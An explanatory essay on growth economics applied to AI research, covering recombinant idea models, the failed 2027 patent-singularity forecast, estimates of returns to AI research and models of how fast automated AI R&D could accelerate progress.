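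One hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. Suppose that one pair in 100 is useful and that people can test 1,000 pairs a year. They find ten useful ideas in the first year. In the second year they have 110 ideas and 5,995 pairs, but they still test 1,000 and find ten. The stock of ideas grows by the same amount every year, however many pairs remain untested. If new ideas make people richer, and people spend a fixed share of their income on testing, the number of tests can grow in proportion to the stock of ideas. If it does, growth is exponential. An explosion in this example would require testing to grow faster than the stock of ideas.

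The number of possible combinations therefore has almost no effect on the growth rate, a result that Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, calls "somewhat disappointing and puzzling". Growth is again limited by research effort, the R of the idea production function, rather than by ideas. Arthur and Polak's simulation has the same limit, because each step ends when the program finds one useful circuit or reaches a maximum number of tests, so the number of circuits can't grow explosively.

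AI research has a similar problem. A developer with 50 training methods can combine them in 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and may need a training run to test each one. A 51st method adds 50 pairs and 1,225 triples, but it doesn't increase the number of combinations the developer can test unless it also reduces the computing power each run needs.

Better predictions of which combinations will work would reduce the number of tests needed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, study AI as a tool for this search. But Jones points out that their growth model avoids explosive growth by assuming that, as the number of combinations grows, further percentage increases in that number eventually yield no increase in new ideas.

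### How long old inventions stay useful

*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) examines obsolescence and ignores the cost of testing. In its simplest model, any two inventions are equally likely to combine, so the number of new inventions per year is proportional to N², where N is the number of inventions so far. When N doubles, inventions arrive four times as fast and the percentage growth rate doubles. If we measure technology by N and hold research effort fixed, this is the case β = −1 from the first section. Solé and colleagues call the date at which such a curve reaches infinity a singularity.

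They then let inventions age, measuring an invention's age by the number of inventions that have come after it. In one version, the chance that inventors will use it falls as a power of its age, age^(−a). With a = 0.5, an invention with 400 successors is half as likely to find a use as one with 100. Adding up these chances over all inventions gives an effective stock of ingredients that grows as N^(1−a). If each new invention needs k ingredients, then

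dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−a))

There is a singularity if the exponent is above 1, or in other words if

k > 1/(1−a)

In the idea production function, β = 1 − k(1−a). Without ageing, two ingredients per invention are enough for a singularity. With a = 0.5, two ingredients give exactly exponential growth, so a singularity needs three, and with a = 0.75 it needs five. Ageing of this kind increases the number of ingredients needed for a singularity but doesn't rule one out, because inventors never completely abandon old inventions.

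In the other version, the chance that an invention is used falls exponentially with its age. The effective stock of ingredients then stops growing, because old inventions lose their usefulness as fast as new ones arrive. With a constant stock, inventors produce the same number of inventions every year, and growth is linear. Growth still looks hyperbolic at first, when nearly every invention is recent, so anyone who fitted a curve to that early period would wrongly predict a singularity.

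This result depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of inventions made since. If inventions went out of use after a certain number of years, an explosion would still be possible, because almost everything would be new in the final years before it. Losses in the TAP equation work this second way, so they lead to explosion or extinction rather than linear growth.

The evidence on ageing is limited. Jones cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit and two co-authors which found that more than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new US patents. This suggests that technologies remain useful for a long time, but it doesn't show how quickly their chance of being used falls as they age.

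### The singularity of 2027

Solé and colleagues fitted the hyperbolic curve to the cumulative number of US patents up to 2010. The best fit to the last few decades put the singularity in 2027, with growth close to what pairwise combination predicts. But patents grew only roughly exponentially during the industrial revolution, and more slowly after that until late in the twentieth century. Solé and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends heavily on which years are fitted. They also warn that economic conditions and patent office policies affect the counts, and they present the paper mainly as a study of the conditions under which singularities can occur.

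There are now 15 more years of data. In the fitted curve, the number of patents is proportional to (2027 − t)^(−0.87). The table continues this curve from patent number 8,000,000, which Patent Librarian's *U.S. Patent Milestones* dates to August 2011. Here, 2027 means the beginning of that year.

| | Patents on the fitted curve | Actual patents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 8 million | 8 million |
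| January 2023 | 26 million | 11.5 million |
| End of 2025 | 86 million | about 12.5 million |

The 2023 figure comes from the patent numbers in a notice from the US patent office (USPTO). Putting the singularity at the end of 2027 would lower the curve's last figure to about 50 million, still four times the actual number.

Annual grants rose after the fit, from 219,614 in 2010 to 354,430 in 2019, according to FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), but then stopped rising. *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) reports about 325,600 grants in 2024 and 325,800 in 2025, and describes a plateau since 2021. The fitted curve gives about 39 million grants for 2025 alone.

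The forecast has failed. The cumulative total now grows almost linearly, as it would with exponential ageing. But it would also grow linearly if the office could examine only a fixed number of applications a year, or if companies lost interest in filing more. The patent counts therefore rule out the curve but don't show which of its assumptions was wrong.

### What inventors combine

Patents also contain more direct evidence of recombination. The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, from a list of about 161,000. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 per cent had at least two. Patents with a single code fell from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by the end of the period.

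New technology codes became much rarer after about 1870, while the number of patents kept growing. Since then, inventors have worked almost entirely with kinds of technology that already had a code. About 60 per cent of patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40 per cent reused an existing one, and this split hardly changed in two centuries.

This is good evidence that inventors combine existing technologies, but it doesn't show that combination makes invention accelerate. The number of combinations in use rose in proportion to the number of patents, while the number of possible combinations rose far faster, and inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of them. So a shortage of possible combinations can't be holding invention back, which fits Weitzman's model better than the TAP equation.

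Inventors don't search at random either. Youn and colleagues calculate that a random search would almost never produce the same combination twice. Among patents with several codes, the share whose codes all came from one broad class of technology fell to about 30 per cent after the Second World War, then rose from about 1970 to around half. Narrow combinations can still matter. Of the 24 codes on the patent for recombinant DNA, 20 came from a single class.

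The codes are an imperfect record of what inventors did, because examiners assign them, and only to the parts of an invention that bear on its novelty. Akcigit and co-authors found that the share of patents with a novel combination rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades, so the constant split may depend on how one defines a combination.

### The number of inventions and the quality of the best

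Even if inventions exploded in number, technology would improve only if some of the new ones were better than existing ones. In Jones's account, when Paul Romer presented calculations of the vast number of possible combinations, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream".

Jones's model treats ideas as recipes. Any set of ingredients is a recipe, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. The quality of each recipe is a random draw, and people use only the best one they have found. How fast the best recipe improves depends on how rare very good recipes are.

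Suppose first that quality has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that each extra point of quality makes a recipe 2.7 times rarer. The best of K recipes then has a quality of about ln K. With 10 ingredients there are about a thousand recipes, and the best has a quality of about 7. With 20 there are about a million and the best is about 14, and with 40 there are about a trillion and the best is about 28. Each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes but raises the quality of the best by only about 0.7. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, quality therefore grows exponentially too, but no faster. In Jones's full model the number of ingredients depends on research effort, so lasting growth requires a growing number of researchers, as in the semi-endogenous model.

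The result changes if outstanding recipes are more common. Suppose that, at any level of quality, a recipe twice as good is only four times as rare. Ten more ingredients then make the best recipe about 32 times as good, and if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, quality grows faster than exponentially. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, lies between these two cases but also gives faster than exponential growth. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where there are very few observations.

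Jones argues that the evidence favours the first case. When outstanding recipes are very rare, each improvement is small, so steady growth requires a growing number of valuable ideas every year. The annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. This evidence is indirect, and the counts also depend on patent policy and on how universities reward publication. The recent plateau in US patents doesn't fit the pattern, although it has lasted only a few years.

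The difference between number and quality also makes a hyperbolic rise in inventions less dramatic than it sounds, because the best invention can improve slowly for almost the whole period. Suppose that people have made a million inventions, that the number is on a hyperbolic path to infinity in 100 years, and that quality has the exponential distribution above. The best invention today scores about 14. A year before the singularity, there will be 100 times as many inventions, and the best will score about 18. A day before, there will be about 36,500 times as many as today, and the best will score about 24.

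Even a count of useful inventions has to allow for replacement. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, the number of circuits ever invented could only rise, but the number in use sometimes fell because one better circuit replaced several others. The same would be true of AI models or training methods. A new method that replaced ten old ones would add one to the number ever invented but reduce the number in use by nine, even though AI systems had improved.

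## How quickly do the returns to AI research diminish?

To measure how quickly research gets harder, we need r, the returns to research, rather than a count of inventions. On a steady path, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues work this out for AI with round numbers. They assume that efficiency triples each year, and that research effort does too. As a continuously compounded rate, a tripling is ln 3, or about 1.1, so

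r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This is exactly the borderline between progress speeding up and slowing down if AI did all the research, so even a modest error in either growth rate could change the conclusion.

### The baseline outside AI

The best-known estimates for other technologies come from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. Assuming that λ = 1, they estimate β at about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole, which makes r about 0.32. If λ is below 1, β is lower too, but r stays about the same. For semiconductors they estimate β at only about 0.2, slightly below Jones's rounder figure of 1/4. Transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, so r is about 5. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give historical values of r of about 7 for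 computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, but they think these may be somewhat too high.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, checked the figure for the whole economy. They added random shocks to the idea production function and found the values of λ and β that made the data from 1948 to 2014 most likely, which gave an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 years of data contain only about as much information on λ and β separately as three years would if the two series were uncorrelated.

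The data can't even rule out that λ is zero, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Nordhaus raised the same objection to experience curves. Most people have other reasons to believe research raises productivity, but the precise value of 0.32 depends on that belief and on how one counts researchers. Bloom and co-authors counted them by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, and critics have argued that other reasonable measures give different results.

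### Chess engines and other software

Software is a closer comparison for AI than the whole economy, and the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform that records how many tests it completes each day. Erdil and colleagues used this number to measure research effort. They measured technology by converting the engine's playing strength into computing power, so efficiency has doubled if a new version plays as well as the old one would on a computer twice as fast.

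Using 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2024, they estimated that λ is 0.39, β is 0.48 and r is 0.83. The standard error of r is 0.15, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 and includes 1. Unlike researchers and productivity, testing and efficiency did not rise in step, so these data give some evidence that effort matters. But effort may have responded to progress, because developers may have run more tests when they expected the engine to improve.

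Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of testing (23 per cent) gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. This overestimates r because growth wasn't steady. If the number of daily tests had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved, and dividing by zero growth in testing would have made r infinite. In the fitted equation, 23 per cent annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could in the long run.

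The ratio can therefore be too high for a young technology with many easy gains left and too low just after a surge in effort, and both conditions could apply to AI.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field. They started with a range of possible values of r from 0.03 to 37 and used that one data point to narrow it.

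| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (used in planning and scheduling) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

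Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and it relies on an especially rough measure of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues derived that measure from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

A field can progress quickly without high returns to research. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving, but its number of authors grew by about 90 per cent a year, compared with about 9 per cent for SAT solving, so vision improved less for each doubling of research effort.

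### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, applied the same method to language models, using the number of papers on language processing and deep learning to measure research effort. Their central estimate is higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and its entire 90 per cent interval lies above 1.

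They don't put much trust in this result, because papers leave out much of the work of people who train models at companies, as well as discoveries from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers and owe a lot to work in computer vision.

They therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers between 2022 and 2025. In continuously compounded terms, computing grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency at about 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guess that about 67 per cent of research money went on computing, and they use that share as its weight. Their figures give

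growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

So r is above 1 if we count papers and just below 1 if we count one company's staff and computing. The second estimate depends little on how staff and computing are weighted. Ho and Whitfill consider shares for computing between 59 and 75 per cent, and r varies only between 0.93 and 0.99.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar central value. It estimates that, on tasks AI can already do, each doubling of effort doubles the research output from a given amount of computing 1.07 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

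Forethought puts r between about 1 and 4, mostly by adjusting the computer vision estimate of 1.4. Eth and Davidson argue that training efficiency leaves out gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and faster ways of running a model, and that counting them might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two. Both factors are judgements rather than measurements, and they are right only if effort on the extra improvements grew no faster than effort on training efficiency. Eth and Davidson also lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the amount of computing hardware stops growing, because some past software progress probably depended on larger experiments.

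Most of these ranges include 1, and the main estimate that excludes it relies on counting papers. So the historical data don't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

Much of the uncertainty in r comes from estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Tadepalli finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and that this is the largest source of uncertainty in the paper's results.

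The estimate behind the ln 3 in the opening example comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses results for about 231 language models on standard tests of predicting text. A model's errors fall in a regular way as developers make it larger or train it on more data, and the paper fits a curve to this relationship. The curve includes a yearly improvement, so that a newer model performs as if it were larger and had more training data than an older model of the same size. Training computation is roughly proportional to size times data, so the two improvements together show how much computation a developer saves.

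The computation needed to reach a given level of performance is estimated to have halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell nearly threefold a year. The 90 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. If research effort tripled each year, that uncertainty alone would put r anywhere from 0.3 to 3.8.

The fitted curve also assumes a constant rate of progress. Ho and colleagues looked for changes of pace by splitting the data at various years and found a marked difference only around 2017, but they had too little data to detect small changes, so we can't be sure that growth was steady enough for the division to be valid. They also calculate that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but this is an extrapolation, and their data include no direct gain of even 10,000-fold.

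The rate of improvement also depends on the task. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, although the game estimates are rougher and cover shorter periods.

Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining. Later estimates that cover the whole process of making a model are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill and co-authors and 10-fold a year from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The table shows the value of r for each rate. The first two rows use Gundlach and co-authors' pretraining rates for small systems and frontier systems.

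| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small systems) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier systems) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

An estimate of r that uses the 10-fold efficiency figure for the whole process should also count effort on the whole process. Counting only the people and computing that went into pretraining would give a misleading r unless effort on the other stages had grown at the same rate.

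### The same invention at different scales

The difference between the first two rows reveals a problem with the usual calculation, which assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computing by the same amount whether a developer trains a small model or a large one. Gundlach and co-authors found that recent algorithms save proportionally more computing at large scale.

Suppose a new training method needs 100 units of computing to reach some level of performance, and the old method needs 1,000. The new method is ten times as efficient. To reach a much higher level, the new method needs 10,000 units and the old one needs a million, so the new method is a hundred times as efficient at that scale. A developer that moved from the smaller scale to the larger one would record another tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency without inventing anything.

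The transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, is one such improvement. According to research that Ho and colleagues cite, some older designs can be more efficient than the transformer at small scale.

Cunningham and colleagues compare two equations to show what this does to measurement. In the usual one, performance P depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training computing T:

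P = A × T

In a deliberately extreme alternative, developers can use better algorithms only if they have enough computing:

P = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises P from 1,000 to 10,000 in both equations. Raising A further to 1,000 raises P to 100,000 in the usual equation but leaves it at 10,000 in the alternative.

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they usually calculate it as P divided by T. If the alternative equation is true and A is already larger than T, this calculation gives T instead of A. Researchers would then report that algorithms had improved exactly as fast as computing power had grown, regardless of what people had discovered.

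The real relationship is probably somewhere between the two equations. But any dependence on scale makes it risky to use a value of r estimated during years of rapid growth in computing to predict progress with fixed hardware. The error could be smaller if algorithms favour large scale only because developers were looking for ones that did. In that case, developers might find others that suit a fixed amount of computing.

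### Better algorithms or better data

Even at a fixed scale, efficiency may improve because of better data rather than a better algorithm. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Developers now filter out poor text before pretraining, and they spend heavily on examples and exercises for later stages of training. A model trained on better data can match an older one while using less computing, and under the usual methods this counts as algorithmic progress.

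If Millidge is right, R should include the effort that went into data. A count of a developer's own researchers could miss much of this effort, for example if outside firms supply the data. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what AI developers spend on data. If that spending has grown faster than staff and computing, the true r is lower than the estimates above.

It also matters whether the gains can continue. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep producing better material for later training, perhaps with AI's help. They also cite an opposing argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the data they have, so a shortage of data need not stop that progress.

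Researchers could separate the effects of algorithms and data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data and comparing the four results. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments on this question because methods and data usually changed together in the published record.

### Counting research effort

The simplest measure of growth in research effort is growth in the number of employees. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as showing that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. But employees include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and new researchers may be less productive than the first ones a company hired.

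The other main input is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. They have no direct figure for the growth of such computing across the industry, so they instead use the growth of the world's total stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year.

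People and computing are weighted by their shares of spending because a company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between them until an extra dollar brings the same gain from either. An input with two-thirds of the spending then accounts for two-thirds of the effect of a small proportional increase in both. If managers misjudge how useful each input is, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than the inputs' actual effects.

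We could also adjust total research spending for changes in prices. But the price of computing falls quickly while salaries don't, and there is no standard price index for a mix of the two.

AI systems that help with research are a third input, which may now be the fastest-growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for in-house coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that use averaged even 5 per cent of research spending, it would have added about 0.23 to the growth of effort over those six months, compared with about 0.52 from everything else. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out of their calculation because nobody outside the companies knows its share of spending and their figure for efficiency comes from earlier years.

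The periods also differ for staff, since Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures mostly come from 2022 onwards. If effort grew more slowly before 2022, dividing the efficiency estimate by the staff figures makes r too low.

Leaving out universities has a similar effect. AI companies use ideas from academic research, and Ho and Whitfill think that universities' research staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than the companies'. Including universities would therefore make measured research effort grow more slowly and raise the estimate of r. But they also note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because they may not work at the scale of the largest models.

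### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

All these estimates treat research effort as a single total. In *second-wave* endogenous growth models, which some followers of Aghion and Howitt prefer, the effect of that effort depends on how many products it is spread across.

Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products, ten on each, and ten researchers can improve a product by 2 per cent a year forever. If the population doubles and people develop twice as many products, 200 researchers work on 20 products, and each product still improves by 2 per cent a year. The products are no harder to improve than before, but an economist who looked only at the totals would see twice the effort and the same growth rate, and would conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

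Bloom and co-authors tried to settle the question by studying individual products, and found that research effort had to keep growing there too. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell describes a 2025 reply by Aghion and co-authors, who argue that each product may get harder to improve, but entrepreneurs can then replace it with a new one that still has easy improvements left. β can therefore be large for every product and still be zero for the economy.

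Trammell found a different problem with second-wave models. In almost all of them, people can make up for a lack of new products by having enough of the old ones. If the 200 researchers in the example worked on only 10 products, each product would improve faster, and if they worked on only one, it would improve faster still. Taken literally, nearly all these models imply that an economy could produce unlimited output in almost no time by quickly shrinking its range of products. Any country or large firm could have tried to exploit this, so the implication counts strongly against the models.

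The exception is a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, in which extra researchers on the same product soon add very little. If that is right, automating research would raise growth less abruptly than the semi-endogenous model predicts, because no number of AI researchers could improve one product very quickly. If the other models are right, researchers have wasted much of their effort on unnecessary variety, and automated researchers could speed up growth just by coordinating better, even if they were no more numerous or capable than people. Trammell thinks this second possibility is much less plausible, and suspects that research productivity has fallen mostly, but not entirely, because ideas have become harder to find.

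The second-wave account could also change the estimates for AI. Suppose a developer triples its research effort each year but also doubles the number of separate projects, adding video, robotics or scientific tools to its work on language. Effort per project then grows only 1.5-fold a year. If efficiency in each project triples, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is ln 3 / ln 1.5, or 2.7, instead of 1. If most of the new effort goes into the same few models, the ratio stays close to 1. To tell which case is closer to the truth, we would need to know how developers divide their staff and computing between projects, as well as how much they have in total.

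## What happens when AI does part of the research?

The idea that AI research could become self-reinforcing goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

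Machines that design better machines won't produce an explosion if the improvements shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, the next improvement is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than 22 per cent better than the first.

### The condition for acceleration

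The idea production function makes this requirement exact. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computing hardware is fixed. Better software is then the only source of extra research effort. If effort grows in step with the level of technology, R = kA for some constant k, and

growth rate of A = δ · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. When people do the research, growth accelerates only if β is negative. With AI contributing to research, growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

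Each doubling of technology takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 14 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 10 months | 3.4 months |

In the last row the intervals sum to just under eight years, at which point the equation gives infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that such a result is harder to get than the economic models suggest. Capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the time from using an AI system for research to having a better one falls rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes a month, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and so on, growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on every date.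 The equation above omits this delay, since every improvement adds to research effort at once.

The assumption that effort grows in proportion to A also needs a defence. If better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If it instead makes training more efficient, the developer gets a more capable system rather than more copies, and the assumption holds only if the extra capability is worth a proportional increase in copies. Tadepalli objects that this kind of model lets many weak researchers replace one great one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, running more copies adds less to research than the equation implies, and making each copy better may add more.

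### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the equation to estimate how quickly AI progress could speed up after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The rest is arithmetic:

1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 76 per cent as long.
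2. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about 10.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) months, which is about 17.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Software on the same hardware would be almost 400 times as good as at the start. The equation would also be close to breaking down, since it gives infinity two months later.

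Chan and colleagues ignore limits from computing or data and assume that r stays at 1.4. They acknowledge that this value is very uncertain. With Ho and Whitfill's other estimate for language models, 0.96, progress would slow instead.

The speed also depends on λ, and a λ of 1.40 is far above the 0.39 estimated for the chess engine Stockfish. If λ were 0.6 and r still 1.4, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. It would also require software to become about a million times as good, so progress might reach a limit first.

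The calculation is cautious, however, in starting from today's rate of progress, as if replacing the researchers made no immediate difference. Chan and colleagues also estimate that one large developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least 2 million expert researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands of people. If such a workforce made research eight times faster from the first day, every interval in the calculation would be an eighth as long, and the 17 months would shrink to about two.

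### A simulation with a jump and a ceiling

The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes both an initial jump and an eventual limit. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by software alone, with computing hardware held fixed. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubled when the improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would, so doubling software doubles the AI workforce by definition.

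They drew four quantities at random from the ranges below and repeated the simulation many times.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ, reduced to allow for fixed computing | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in thinking because people get in one another's way and experiments need computing power. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a 15-fold speed-up. Five AI researchers they cite estimated about 10-fold when asked directly and 28-fold when asked about each source of the gain separately. The choice of an eight-fold speed-up is deliberately conservative.

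Estimates of the distance to the limit are mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden compare the computing needed to train an AI system with a rough figure for what a human brain uses over 30 years of learning. They then guess how much better than a brain a system could learn, for example by studying only relevant material. Each year of progress stands for a tenfold gain, so the median of 11 years means software could become 100 billion times as efficient. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

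| AI progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing. If computing is fixed, the equivalent of three years of recent AI progress therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement.

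If we work through their procedure with every quantity at its median, software progress starts at eight times its recent pace. It peaks at about 9.3 times after three months, when r has fallen to 1, and slows to less than three times by the end of the year. The total for the year is a little over three years of AI progress, compared with four if the pace had stayed at eight times. At median values, nearly all of the speed comes from the assumed initial jump. The feedback adds a little at first but doesn't make up for the later slowdown.

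Feedback matters much more in the extreme cases. Fitting ten years of progress into one year usually requires returns that stay high for a long time and a limit that is very far away. Davidson and Houlden consider that combination plausible but unlikely.

They also tried two changes to the model. In one, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, which partly addresses Ord's point about delay. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research before it can do all of the work, which uses up some of the easy improvements early. Neither change altered the main conclusions. But all versions depend on the same rough ranges, and Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers nobody should trust.

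### Adding hardware and the rest of the economy

If AI can improve software, it can also help design chips, and a richer economy can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a technological loop, in which progress in one sector helps research in the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth accelerates if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

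Suppose, as a simple case, that AI does a share f of the research tasks in a field, and that 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort there by f per cent. Technology in that field then eventually improves by f × r per cent. The amount of AI labour depends on how good the software is, how good the chips are and how many chips there are. Growth accelerates if 1 per cent more AI labour leads to improvements that together add more than another 1 per cent, which requires the loop strengths to sum to more than 1.

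The values of r from the previous section are about 1 for AI software, 5 for semiconductors and 0.32 for the whole economy. With these values, the condition reproduces Davidson and colleagues' thresholds.

| What AI partly automates | Sum of loop strengths | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × f | 17% |
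| All research and all production | about 7.5 × f | 13% |

In the last row, automating production adds 1 × f, because AI labour raises output and a fixed share of output is spent on more chips. General research adds 0.32 × f through higher productivity. If about a third of income already goes to the owners of ordinary capital, this rises to 0.48 × f, because a more productive economy also builds more machinery. The total is 1 + 5 + 0.48 + 1, or about 7.5.

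Automating all software research, and nothing else, gives a loop strength of exactly 1. This is the threshold for an explosion, so a small amount of automation elsewhere would be enough to cross it. The 13 per cent needed for an explosion includes only tasks that AI does without people and where more AI labour would keep raising output, so the tasks machines have already taken over do not all count towards it.

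These thresholds depend heavily on the estimate of 5 for hardware, which Eth and Davidson suspect is somewhat too high. If the true value were 2.5, AI would have to do 40 per cent of hardware research, rather than 20 per cent, for hardware alone to cross the threshold, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 20 per cent. The condition determines whether growth accelerates but not when, and hardware improvements take time. Chan and colleagues note that better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction, while a developer can use better software almost immediately.

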